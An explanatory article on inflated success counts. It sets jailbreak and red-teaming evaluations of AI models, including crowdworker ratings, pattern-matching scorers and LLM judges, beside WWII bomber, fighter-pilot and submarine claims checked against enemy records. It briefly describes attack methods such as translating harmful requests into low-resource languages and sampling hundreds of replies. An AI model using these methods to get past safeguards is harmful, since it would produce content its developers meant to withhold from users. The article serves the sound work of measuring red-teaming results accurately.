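# Overstated success in the reports of human testers and automated graders

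## What a reported success is, and how the count goes wrong

Overstated success is the gap between the number of attempts reported as successful and the smaller number that better evidence confirms. Armed forces have measured it since the Second World War by comparing the claims of aircrews, gunners and ships' crews with photographs, wreckage and enemy records. The same gap appears in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), where the verdict on an attempt may come from the person who made it, from grading software, or from the AI system that did the work. Reports can also understate success, and the same arithmetic produces both errors.

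The same attempt could count as a success or a failure depending on which assessor's rating is used. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, tried to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A separate language model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies, scored each reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score as the measure of the whole conversation. For 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks, three other people then read the transcript and rated it on the crowdworkers' scale. The crowdworkers' ratings and the model's scores tended to move together, but not perfectly.

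The experiment was an example of red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make an AI model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that an assessor judges successful.

An automated grader is software that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The simplest graders apply a rule, such as counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Others are classifiers trained on labeled examples, or LLM judges, which are general large language models (LLMs) that follow written grading instructions.

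Battle damage assessment is the military process of judging what an attack hit and what effect it had. Commanders use it to decide whether to strike again. Assessment was easy in early battles because they were confined in space and time, as Diehl and Sloan point out in *Battle Damage Assessment*, so a commander could watch events as they happened. Aerial bombing put the target far from anyone who could inspect it, and the first remedy was to ask the aircrews.

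### Four possible outcomes

Calling a report wrong requires better evidence to compare it with. This evidence, the reference standard, may be enemy records, a ground survey or a panel of independent reviewers, and it doesn't have to be perfect. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automated graders with human labels and used the term "agreement" instead of "correctness" because the human labels contain errors too.

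One of Mu's tests gives a real example of the four possible outcomes. JailbreakBench, an LLM judge that gives a single overall verdict, graded 330 replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Human labelers had marked 73 of these replies as successful jailbreaks. The counts below follow from the percentages Mu published.

| | Really worked | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as a success | 55 (true successes) | 30 (false successes) | 85 |
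| Reported as a failure | 18 (missed successes) | 227 (true failures) | 245 |
| Total | 73 | 257 | 330 |

Precision is the share of reported successes that are real (55 of 85, or 65%). Recall is the share of real successes that the assessor reports (55 of 73, or 75%). The false-success rate is the share of real failures that the assessor reports as successes (30 of 257, or 12%). Medicine uses the same table but has other names for these measures. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", and uses "specificity" for one minus the false-success rate.

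The inflation ratio is the number of reported successes divided by the number of real ones, here 85 / 73, or 1.16. It equals recall divided by precision. Recall is the number of correctly reported successes divided by the number of real successes, and precision is the same number divided by the number of reported successes, so the shared numerator cancels.

The grader was wrong about 48 replies, but its total was off by only 12 because 18 missed successes offset 18 of the 30 false ones. So a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence that the individual reports are correct. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the replies, but a grader that labeled every reply a failure would have reached 78%.

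### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose that a share *p* of all attempts really work. The assessor reports a share *r* of these (the recall), which contributes *r·p* to the reported rate. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, really fail, and the assessor reports a share *f* of those as successes (the false-success rate), which contributes *f*·(1 − *p*). The reported rate *R* is the sum:

*R* = *r·p* + *f*·(1 − *p*)

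Several fields use this equation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies it to red teaming, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it for disease surveys, where epidemiologists also use it to estimate the true rate from the reported one.

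Dividing both sides by *p* gives the inflation ratio as *r* + *f*·(1 − *p*)/*p*. The first term is at most 1, but the second grows without limit as real successes become rare.

Take an assessor who reports 90% of real successes and mistakes 5% of real failures for successes, and let there be 1,000 attempts.

| Real successes | True successes reported | False successes | Total reported | Precision | Inflation ratio |
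|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 67 | 27% | 3.35 |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 135 | 67% | 1.35 |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 475 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 900 | 810 | 5 | 815 | 99% | 0.91 |

The assessor is equally careful and honest in every row, and only the share of attempts that fail changes. When 100 attempts in 1,000 work, there are 900 failures to misread, and the 45 false successes far outnumber the 10 missed ones. When 500 work, there are only 25 false successes and 50 missed ones. The two errors balance where *p* = *f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*), which for this assessor is one third. For an LLM judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, Lee and colleagues put the balance point at 75%, so it overstates every true rate below that.

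*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI systems for penetration testing (authorized attacks on computer systems), describes a red-teaming tool that reported a large number of jailbreaks. On inspection, most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scorer had matched and recorded as a success. The paper gives typical pattern-matching scorers a recall of about 0.9 and a false-success rate of about 0.3. Such errors matter because red teamers often work where real successes are scarce. If 100 of 1,000 attacks work, such a scorer reports 360 successes, 270 of them false.

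The equation also implies that a judge's errors can distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two AI systems that attackers defeat equally often, in half of all attempts. The judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each system, but the mix of errors differs. On the first system its recall is 0.9 and its false-success rate is 0.3, so the measured rate is 0.6. On the second, its recall is 0.76 and its false-success rate is 0.16, so the measured rate is 0.46. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer. This can happen with real systems too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of judge often mistook a particular safe behavior of the model Claude 2.1 for harmful behavior, an error that was rare with other models.

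So *r* and *f* depend on the material being assessed as well as on the assessor. Mu's 330 replies included no outright refusals, which are the easiest failures to recognize. Adding refusals would probably lower the same grader's false-success rate.

Missed successes can also distort the count badly. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) compares eight LLM graders on one set of responses and reports attack success rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. Four of the smaller graders had labeled answers that complied with the request as "evasive". All eight graded the same responses, so there was only one true rate, and at least some of their figures must be far off.

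### Four sources of inflation

A high count can come from several quite different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

The most familiar cause is honest error under poor visibility. The British bomber crews of 1941 had to judge at night, from a height and often under fire, whether they had found the right town. An assessor in that position makes mistakes in both directions, and by the arithmetic above the mistakes inflate the count if most attempts fail. An automated judge that rates computer code without running it likewise lacks the most useful evidence about whether the code works. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes models that, after further training, produced many answers that Python could not parse, while their scores from LLM judges stayed high. Tests that ran the code still distinguished the damaged models from the original. This was a single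 incident, and its cause is unresolved.

Expectation or interest can affect how people judge doubtful cases. Someone who has spent an hour on an attack, or who needs a good result, may read an ambiguous outcome as a success, and will then report more of the real successes as successes but also more of the failures. The same influence can affect the choice of standard for judging success. Both of the human-labeled datasets in Mu's comparison came from research groups that had also proposed one of the six graders, and Mu warns that a grader and a dataset from the same source may share assumptions about what a jailbreak is. An assessor with no stake in the result may help, but a better ability to tell successes from failures does not.

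Several people can also count the same success. If three gunners fire at an aircraft and it falls, each may truthfully report that the aircraft they fired at came down, and the total is three. The same problem occurs in software security, where many testers may find the same flaw. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested whether an LLM judge could recognize such duplicates, using 48 reports that describe only ten defects. Even if all 48 were accurate, a simple tally would overstate the number of defects by a factor of 4.8. Someone has to compare the reports with each other to find this error, because checking them one at a time won't reveal it.

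The last source of inflated counts is a loose definition of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, with 50 requests to each of three models. When an attack counted as a success if at least one reply contained no refusal phrase, 144 of the 150 cases succeeded (96.0%). An LLM judge that also assessed how specific and convincing the reply was passed only 4 (2.7%). They stress that the disagreement alone does not establish which grader is wrong, and they had no independent labels for the individual replies. They did review 50 final replies from one of the models, and 31 of these merely translated the request back into English. Those 31 are successes if success means only the absence of a refusal, but hardly anyone who wanted to know whether the model was dangerous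 would accept them.

A definition of success can also be loose about the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack had a single reply per request while the other could pick the most promising of 392. A request with a 1% chance of drawing a harmful reply on each try has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. Such a count may be accurate, but succeeding at least once in 392 tries is easier than succeeding in one. Extra tries also produce more false successes. If each harmless reply has a 5% chance of being wrongly counted as a success, and the errors are independent, 20 harmless replies have a 64% chance of producing at least one reported success.

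### Bias and disagreement

How closely assessors agree does not show whether their total is too high. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, imagine teams of friends who share a rifle at a shooting arcade. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. This is bias, an error with a direction, so we can predict where the next shot will land. Shots scattered widely around the bull's-eye would be random error, which allows no such prediction.

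Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree on a share *a* of the cases, and chance alone would make them agree on a share *c*, kappa is (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, and the agreement expected by chance is 52%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 0.69. The same doctor calls the recording abnormal in all three disagreements, and so reports 9 abnormal recordings to the other's 6, or 50% more. If the disagreements had split two to one, the totals would have been 8 and 7, and kappa would have been 0.68. Kappa therefore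 does not show whether one doctor reports many more abnormal recordings than the other, or which doctor is right.

Even random errors can inflate a count of successes. If an assessor misjudges 5% of the real successes and 5% of the real failures, 100 real successes in 1,000 attempts become 140 reported ones, of which 95 are true and 45 are false. Repeating the judgment can remove much of this excess if the errors are independent. The Windows benchmark, for example, gives its judge the same evidence three times and takes the majority verdict. With independent errors of 5%, a majority of three would reduce the count from 140 to about 106. If the same feature misleads the judge every time, as the quoted phrases misled the pattern-matching scorer, all three verdicts will be wrong and the count will stay at 140.

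## British bomber crews and the Butt Report, 1941

For the first two years of the Second World War, Britain's Bomber Command judged its night raids mainly by what the crews reported when they landed. In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, an economist working for the prime minister's scientific adviser, compared these reports with photographs from the bombers' cameras. In his study, known as the Butt Report, he concluded that only one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

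### What the crews could see

Bomber Command flew mostly at night because German fighters had shot down too many of its aircraft by day. Navigators relied on dead reckoning, calculating their position from speed, heading, elapsed time and estimated wind. *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961) describes how Wellington bomber crews did this in 1940. They flew by dead reckoning to the Dutch coast, used a landmark there to work out the wind, and flew on to a second landmark near the target. They had to find the target by map reading, often with flares that failed to light and searchlights shining in their eyes. If the wind changed on the way, the crew might not know.

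Air Vice-Marshal Coningham, who commanded one of the bomber groups, collected examples of crews' mistakes. Some pilots had relied on a forecast wind, flown above solid cloud and bombed through a gap. They were sure the target lay below, but they were as much as a hundred miles off course. Crews who could not find their own base on the way home were "nearly always" certain they had found the target.

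British bomber crews gave detailed reports of their raids. After a raid on Berlin in October 1940, crews named the power stations and railway yards they had bombed and described fires visible from 100 miles away. A month later, crews of Wellington bombers reported huge explosions and merging lines of fire at the Krupp arms works in Essen. Hampden bombers began arriving an hour before the last Wellingtons left, but only one Hampden crew reported a large blaze. The Wellington group's staff decided that the Hampdens must have missed Essen. One Wellington had brought back a photograph showing woods, which the staff dismissed as "not operationally important".

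Estimates of damage often rested on the same reports. Bomber Command's adviser on oil targets, D. A. C. Dewdney, estimated the damage to each German oil plant from the weight of bombs aimed at it, assuming that they had landed an average of 300 yards from the aiming point. He argued that a target must have suffered in proportion to the bombs dropped over it, even if photographs showed little damage. His reasoning assumed that the crews had found the plants.

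In December 1940 a new unit of Spitfires began to bring back good daylight photographs of the targets. About 100 crews had reported bombing Mannheim on the night of 16 December and leaving the town center in flames, but the photographs showed bombs scattered over a wide area. Some of the leading crews had started fires in the wrong place, and later crews had aimed at those fires, so their errors were not independent. The British had dropped nearly 14,000 incendiary bombs, but the Germans estimated that only about 1,000 had fallen and that 40 to 50 aircraft had taken part (Richards, 1953, *Royal Air Force 1939-1945*).

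The results at Gelsenkirchen were worse. By late December, 196 aircraft had reported attacking its two oil plants with 260 tons of high explosive. The photographs showed no major damage to either plant and few bomb craters nearby.

Rauch (2002) notes in *Assessing Airpower's Effects* that photographs taken during a raid often exaggerated the damage because of the smoke and flames, while interpreters of later photographs missed damage hidden under roofs. But hidden damage could not explain the lack of craters around the Gelsenkirchen plants.

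### Butt's comparison

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted a broader check, and Butt carried it out in the first half of August 1941. His main evidence came from cameras in the bombers. A photograph of the ground below an aircraft at about the moment it bombed could show where the aircraft was, even if its bombs had done no damage.

*Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015) explains that to take such a picture, a crew member had to release a large flash through the aircraft's flare chute and close the camera's shutter when the light was brightest. A simpler camera without the shutter produced a poorer but usable image. The pilot also had to fly level over the target, often under fire. Specialists on the ground then tried to match each picture to a place on the map.

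Butt's photographs came from about 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July, and War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* gives the number of targets as 48. The report counted 650 photographs, but Webster and Frankland correct this to 633, from more than 500 flights. Butt compared the position in each photograph with the target in the crew's report, and also studied summaries of the operations. Bomber Command received his findings on 18 August 1941.

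Butt counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. This was a generous test, since five miles is 29 times the average bombing error of 300 yards that planners had assumed, and a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles. Webster and Frankland point out that many of the aircraft that passed would have dropped their bombs in open country.

| Condition | Share of reported attacks within five miles | Reported attacks for each one within five miles |
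|---|---|---|
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 1.5 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 | 2.5 |
| All reported attacks | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| The Ruhr industrial area | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 | 15 |

The middle column is precision, where success means bombing within five miles of the target. The last column is the inflation ratio, provided every crew who bombed within that distance reported attacking the target.

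The inflation was six times as great under a new moon as under a full one. The differences between places also fit the idea that crews overstated their success more when they could see less, but visibility was not the only thing that varied. French ports lay on a coastline that crews could recognize, but they were also close to Britain. The Ruhr was hazy with industrial smoke and strongly defended. German ports also had water that crews could see, and raids on them could do real harm. Richards reports that after two heavy raids on Kiel in April 1941, its three main naval shipyards temporarily lost 60%, 25% and 100% of their production.

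### Aircraft attacking and aircraft sent

All of these shares leave out the aircraft that never reported an attack because of bad weather, mechanical trouble, enemy action or failure to find the target. According to Webster and Frankland, Bomber Command sent out 6,103 aircraft in the period, 4,065 of the crews claimed to have attacked, and about 1,200 aircraft came within five miles of the target. This is about 30% of the aircraft that claimed an attack and 20% of those sent. For the Ruhr, counting every aircraft sent lowers the share from 10% to about 7%.

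Later accounts sometimes mix up the two denominators, and some say that only 5% of all the aircraft sent came within five miles of the target. The official totals rule this out as an average, although it is roughly what Butt's figures imply for moonless nights. A commander could use the share of attacking aircraft that came within five miles to judge how far to trust a crew's report, but needed the share of all aircraft sent to know how much of the force was reaching its targets.

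The totals also give a rough false-success rate of 58%. About 4,900 of the aircraft sent did not come within five miles of the target, and some 2,865 of these reported an attack anyway.

Darkness made the target harder to find, and it may also have made failures harder to recognize. Butt's proportions cannot separate these effects, but the first alone could explain why precision dropped from two in five to one in fifteen. The same drop would have occurred if the false-success rate had stayed at 58% while the share of aircraft that reached the target fell from 28% to 4%.

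### The commanders' objections

Sir Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, did not believe the figures, because he thought such inaccurate bombing could not have caused the known damage to Germany. But much of the evidence for that damage came from intelligence reports, which had also described direct hits on the Gelsenkirchen plants. In October 1940, Peirse himself had estimated that between one in five and one in three of the aircraft he sent attacked their main target, depending on the distance. Butt's figure of one in five matched the bottom of that range, but it allowed a five-mile margin.

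Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, Peirse's senior staff officer, objected that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, but the sample size was not a serious weakness. For 500 independent flights, the margin of error on an overall share of one in three would be about four percentage points either way. The real margin was wider because aircraft on the same raid shared the same weather, and it was wider still for subgroups such as flights on moonless nights.

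The choice of crews could have mattered more. Saundby suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, which would have made the force look worse than it was. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later said that the commanders gave the cameras to their best crews. Neither man appears to have offered figures.

Another objection was that a photograph of the wrong place did not prove that the bombs had fallen there. Butt acknowledged that crews had taken nearly half of the pictures before or after they bombed. He kept these pictures because he could still compare the place shown with the navigator's calculated position. They are good evidence of navigational error but weaker evidence of where the bombs fell. But a short delay could not explain most of the failures, since an aircraft flying at 180 miles per hour takes 100 seconds to cover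 five miles.

Saundby and Sir Charles Portal, the head of the Royal Air Force, also blamed unusually bad weather in June and July. The weather could have made the overall figure too pessimistic as a guide to other months, but it would not make the crews' reports for those two months any more accurate. The results also did not soon improve. *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* describes an October review in which the command's own researchers found that only 15% of aircraft had bombed within five miles, which is below Butt's result on either denominator.

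Portal added that only 24% of German bombers had reached their target areas over Britain. If so, the problem was common to night bombing, and the figure did little to support trusting the British crews' reports.

Postwar evidence also supports Butt's general picture. Richards states that 49% of the bombs dropped on south-west Germany between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country. Richards gives this figure only for that region, though later writers often apply it to all of Bomber Command's bombs. It can't be used to check Butt's one-in-three figure, because it counts bombs instead of aircraft and covers an earlier period. It also doesn't show how close the bombs fell to their targets, since a bomb that missed by twenty miles could still hit a town and one that landed within five miles could hit a field.

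### Cameras, navigation and policy

Portal thought that Butt's figures might be far from accurate, but he agreed with Cherwell that night navigation urgently needed to improve. Cameras were part of the answer, and Bomber Command's stock of night cameras grew from 22 in January 1941, when it should have had 168, to about 200 by September. One group's headquarters objected to using them to check navigation, for fear that crews would again see the camera as "the official spy". Three days later Bomber Command ruled that night photography was meant partly to confirm where the aircraft had been when it attacked. A new research section under Dr. Basil Dickins began to analyze the results regularly.

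The report also affected the choice of targets. Under a directive of July 1941, Bomber Command was to attack railway centers, which made little sense if nine in ten of the crews who claimed to have attacked targets in the Ruhr had not come within five miles of them. The command largely gave up trying to hit particular factories and railways and turned to bombing whole towns, known as area bombing. Webster and Frankland stress that this change had already begun and that Butt's findings hastened it.

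In September the Air Staff, the RAF's central planners, proposed to destroy 43 German towns with a force of 4,000 heavy bombers. They assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft sent would attack the target, so the force would have to take off with 75,000 tons of bombs a month to drop 18,750 tons there. Churchill doubted that bombing could decide the war, and he pointed out that perfect accuracy would help as much as quadrupling the force. In November, after heavy losses, the Air Staff told Bomber Command to conserve its strength until the spring.

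By then it expected to have Gee, a system that let navigators fix their position from radio signals. *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of Canada's official air force history, gives a mixed account of Gee's first months in 1942. Bomber Command's researchers thought Gee had doubled the number of aircraft arriving over the target area. But even a good fix could place an aircraft only within a diamond three to four miles long and half a mile across at its widest. When 69 aircraft set out to bomb Cologne by Gee alone in April, some of the bombs fell ten miles away.

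Crews still had to judge the last few miles by eye and could be sure they had hit a target when they had missed it. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, many reported that they had recognized the town and its river and seen fires burning in the streets. Their photographs showed that almost the whole force had bombed forest fires.

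## Aircraft shot down and ships sunk in the Second World War

The photographs used in the Butt Report showed where a bomber had been, but seldom what its bombs had done. Claims to have shot down aircraft or sunk ships can be checked better, because the side that lost them usually kept a record. After the war, researchers compared British fighter pilots' claims with German records, and American submarine captains' claims with Japanese records. Both groups had greatly overstated their successes, but the researchers also found gaps and mistakes in the evidence they used to check the claims.

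### British claims on 15 September 1940

In the Battle of Britain, Germany tried to win control of the air over southern England. On 15 September 1940 the German air force made two large daylight raids on London, and British pilots and anti-aircraft gunners claimed 185 German aircraft. The British official history, in its chapter *The Battle of Britain*, puts the real loss at 60, which gives an inflation ratio of 3.1. The historian Alfred Price counts 56 aircraft lost, for a ratio of 3.3, and separately lists three that returned damaged beyond repair. Those three would explain most of the difference between the two totals.

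German pilots did almost as badly that day. They claimed 77 British fighters when the real loss, by Price's count, was 28.

Price stresses that nobody had inflated the British figure for propaganda and that every claim rested on an individual combat report. The rules for these reports looked strict. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, had described them to Parliament that August, in an exchange recorded in Hansard (1940). An aircraft counted as "certainly destroyed" only if someone had seen it hit the ground or sea, break up in the air or go down in flames. Intelligence officers questioned pilots when they landed, and again in doubtful cases. Public announcements left out the lower categories, "probably destroyed" and "damaged". Sinclair was confident that the reports tended to understate the number of aircraft destroyed, because many damaged aircraft never reached home and nobody claimed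 the victories of pilots who failed to return.

But the rules asked only whether an aircraft had come down, so they did nothing to stop several pilots from claiming the same one.

### Nine claims for one bomber

During the noon raid, a Dornier bomber lost an engine and fell behind its formation over London, and several fighters attacked it. According to Price's lecture in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 29* (2003), three of the crew then bailed out, and the bomber flew on across the city on autopilot. Sergeant Ray Holmes, who had run out of ammunition, rammed it with his Hurricane fighter, and the wreck landed in front of Victoria Station. Nine pilots from five squadrons claimed it. Price could trace all nine claims to the same aircraft because no other bomber came down within 20 miles of central London in that action.

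Each squadron's intelligence officer approved the claims and sent them to the fighter group's headquarters at Uxbridge, where the staff logged nine victories. Devitt (2020), a curator at the RAF Museum, explains in *Citizen Airman 2* that two officers at Uxbridge had to collate every claim received by 7 p.m. in time for the BBC's nine o'clock news. They had neither the time nor the staff to work out which claims described the same aircraft.

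Price found at least fifteen bombers that more than one pilot had claimed. If the Victoria Station Dornier was one of them and the other fourteen had only two claims each, duplicates would account for 22 of the 129 excess claims. The true number is higher because some of the fourteen had more than two claims, but nobody seems to have established by how much. Some of the other excess claims were probably for aircraft that looked certain to crash but got away. One Dornier was hit by more than 200 bullets and still reached France on one engine, although it never flew again.

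Claims were most inflated in crowded fights. Squadron Leader Douglas Bader's "Big Wing", five squadrons that fought together, claimed 52 aircraft that day. Price could confirm only five of these victories, plus two that the wing shared with other units. On four more occasions its pilots had fired at aircraft already going down. Even with full credit for the shared victories, the wing's inflation ratio was 7.4, compared with about 2.7 for the rest of the defenders. Some of the unconfirmed claims may have been real, but a great many would have to be real to close that gap.

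The difference mattered because RAF commanders were arguing about whether to fight in such large formations. Judged by the claims alone, the wing had scored more than a quarter of the day's victories. Price concludes that it shot down somewhat fewer aircraft than the same squadrons would have if they had fought singly or in pairs, and that its claims led people to overrate its tactics for many years. But he credits the wing with badly shaking the German crews, who had expected to meet the last remnants of a beaten force.

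### What the German records could settle

In 1947 the government published a comparison for the whole battle, recorded in Hansard's *Battle of Britain enemy losses*. The RAF had claimed 2,692 aircraft destroyed between July and October 1940, while German records showed 1,733, a ratio of 1.55. Another 643 German aircraft had been damaged. Counting these as destroyed would cut the ratio to 1.13, but most would not have met the RAF's own definition of "destroyed".

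The minister told Parliament that the claims had been well above the losses during the heaviest fighting but below them in the quieter opening and closing phases. This pattern fits the double-counting explanation, since fewer fighters would have been chasing each bomber in a small action. But the claims in the quieter phases look low partly because of how the Germans counted their losses. For October, the comparison sets 260 claims against 325 aircraft destroyed. The official history gives a similar German loss of 328, but this includes night bombers that crashed while landing on poor airfields. It estimates that the defenders destroyed only about 200 aircraft in daylight raids. If nearly all the British claims came from daylight fighting, they were about 30% too high in October as well.

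A loss record is therefore a poor guide to who caused the loss. Checking claims also requires the record that the enemy kept for its own use. In public announcements during the battle, the German High Command admitted losing only 896 of the 1,733 aircraft. Anyone who trusted those announcements would have thought the British claims were three times the true number.

Counting wrecks would have given the British too low a total. Of the 56 aircraft that Price lists for 15 September, 35 came down on English soil and 21 fell in the sea.

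Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, who led the RAF's Fighter Command, acknowledged in a despatch printed in The London Gazette (1946) that two or more fighters sometimes fired at the same aircraft without realizing it. He thought the resulting double counting was fairly balanced by aircraft recorded only as "probable" or "damaged" that never got home, and that the totals were "perhaps not far out". Both errors occurred, but he had no measurement of either, and over the whole battle overcounting far exceeded undercounting. On 11 September, for example, the defenders lost 29 aircraft and the Germans lost 25, but overcounting led the defenders to believe that they had dealt the Luftwaffe a serious setback.

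### From a captain's report to a wartime credit

American submarine captains in the Pacific often had less evidence for their claims than the fighter pilots did. When submerged, they attacked by periscope or by sonar alone, and they made most of their surface attacks at night. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, most of the claimed hits that Japanese sources did not support rested on signs such as an explosion at about the expected time, a blip fading from the radar screen, or a ship's propellers going silent.

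The captain described the attack in a patrol report, and senior commanders reviewed the report. They accepted almost every claim, which the article describes as more surprising than the captains' optimism. The Submarine Operations Research Group, a team of analysts on Admiral Charles Lockwood's staff, then entered the commanders' assessments in a master list. John Alden, a retired US Navy commander and wartime submariner, checked this list against the patrol reports and found it an accurate compilation. The list's weakness was that all its information came from the American side.

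American codebreakers had better information because they were reading Japanese radio messages in which ships reported attacks and damage. In April 1944 the captain of USS *Trigger* reported that he had sunk three passenger-cargo ships. He said that one had exploded, that he had watched another settle by the stern, and that the third was stopped and low in the water when he last saw it. According to the intercepted messages, one ship sank and the other two were undamaged. The captain of USS *Permit* claimed to have sunk the oiler *Shiretoko* in September 1943, but the Japanese towed it away for repair. It survived further torpedo hits before American aircraft sank it in 1945.

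The Navy guarded these intercepts so closely that the research group apparently never saw them. The patrol reports also show little sign that anyone told the captains how often they were wrong. The League's article suggests that not telling them may have helped morale, but that it also made them less likely to attack again and make sure a ship had sunk.

### Two pairs of totals

In January 1943 the heads of the Army and Navy agreed to set up the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee to establish Japan's actual losses. According to the foreword of its report, *Japanese Naval and Merchant Shipping Losses During World War II* (1947), the committee used captured documents, prisoners' statements, Allied intelligence and several Japanese lists of lost ships. All its members had to agree on each assessment.

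Historians have set two different claims against two different versions of the committee's total.

| Claimed sunk by submarines | Credited by the committee | Inflation ratio, ships | Inflation ratio, tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 ships, 10 million tons (Lockwood's command) | 1,314 ships, 5.32 million tons | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 2,662 ships, 10.75 million tons (research group's list) | 1,392 ships, 5.61 million tons | 1.9 | 1.9 |

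The figure of 1,314 comes from the Joint Army-Navy Assessment Committee's *Summaries of Japanese Shipping Losses*. The figure of 1,392, which Alden and others quote, is almost certainly a mistake. A separate table in the summaries lists 78 ships for which the committee thought a particular American weapon or force was only the "probable" cause of the sinking. According to a note, the main totals already include these ships. Adding them again turns 1,314 into 1,392, and turns 201 warships and 1,113 merchant ships into 214 and 1,178, the split that the U.S. Naval Institute gives. Also, only 55 of the 78 were submarine sinkings. With the correct total, the research group's list has a ratio of 2.0 for both ships and tonnage.

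It is less clear why the command claimed 4,000 ships when its analysts listed 2,662 as sunk. Including the 1,005 ships they listed as damaged would bring the total to 3,667. But the command's figure of 10 million tons is close to the tonnage for sinkings alone.

Neither comparison is fair to the captains. The wartime claims covered vessels of every size, down to small sampans, while the committee left out merchant vessels under 500 gross tons. Some 841 of the 2,662 claimed sinkings came from gunfire and similar attacks, almost all on very small craft. Submarine crews made most of these attacks on the surface in daylight, when they could see the result. A captain could therefore sink a fishing boat, report it correctly and still add to the apparent inflation. Small craft add much less to the tonnage than to the number of ships, which may be why the command's tonnage figure looks so much less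 inflated.

### The same torpedo attacks, checked one by one

Alden avoided this problem by comparing individual attacks. He and Craig McDonald matched the research group's list against Japanese loss records and the intercepted messages. Alden then counted a torpedo attack as a success if it hit its target, even if the torpedo was a dud and did negligible damage.

| | Really hit | Really missed | Total |
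|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed as a hit | 1,697 | 971 | 2,668 |
| Claimed as a miss | 116 | 1,459 | 1,575 |
| Total | 1,813 | 2,430 | 4,243 |

The inflation ratio is 1.47, about half the ratio implied by the command's figure of 4,000 ships. The captains reported 94% of their hits (recall), but they also reported 40% of their misses as hits, so 64% of the hits they reported were real (precision).

Captains' claims to have sunk a ship were more reliable than their claims to have damaged one. Alden finds that 71% of the ships claimed as sunk by torpedo had sunk, 8% were damaged and 20% had escaped undamaged. Of the ships claimed as damaged, 65% had escaped. Captains often claimed damage when they had heard an explosion but seen nothing, or when the target was gone by the time they surfaced.

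### Lockwood's explanation

When Lockwood saw the committee's figures, he blamed defective torpedoes for most of the gap between them and his captains' claims. His submarines had fired 14,748 torpedoes, and he argued that the claims might have been much closer to the truth if every torpedo had worked as designed. He accepted the committee's count of sinkings but thought it fairly safe to assume that the other ships his captains had claimed were at least damaged.

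Alden's figures show that this assumption was wrong, since most of the ships falsely claimed as sunk had not been hit at all. But the torpedoes were faulty, and some of their faults could deceive a careful observer. A torpedo that exploded just short of a ship threw up the same column of water as a hit. According to the League's article, such early explosions are the only logical explanation for the many ships that seemed to blow up and then reported no damage.

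Other faults, such as a torpedo running too deep or passing under a ship without exploding, gave the captain no explosion to misread. They would still raise the inflation ratio by reducing the number of real hits, but they can't explain why captains reported so many misses as hits. German, Italian and Japanese submariners also made many claims that nobody could verify, so the problem was not limited to American torpedoes. Alden accepts that malfunctions caused many misses, but he also thinks that captains read their results too optimistically. He doesn't estimate how much each contributed, and many of the malfunctions are now impossible to prove.

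### Errors in the committee's list

The committee made mistakes too. A later Naval Submarine League article summarizes Alden's proposed corrections, which draw on declassified intercepts and on Japanese research that few Americans could read. He would add about 130 ships to the submarines' total and remove about 60. These roughly 190 errors partly cancel, so the total would rise by only about 70 ships, or 5%. He would also revise or question the credits of 143 submarines.

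Some of the errors date from the committee's early months, when it credited submarines with "Unknown Marus", meaning unidentified Japanese merchant ships. It soon required other evidence, but 26 of these credits stayed in the final report. When several submarines attacked the same convoy, the committee sometimes credited the wrong one. Researchers can detect this by comparing when each submarine fired with when the Japanese recorded the hit. These mistakes make two captains' scores wrong but do not affect the total.

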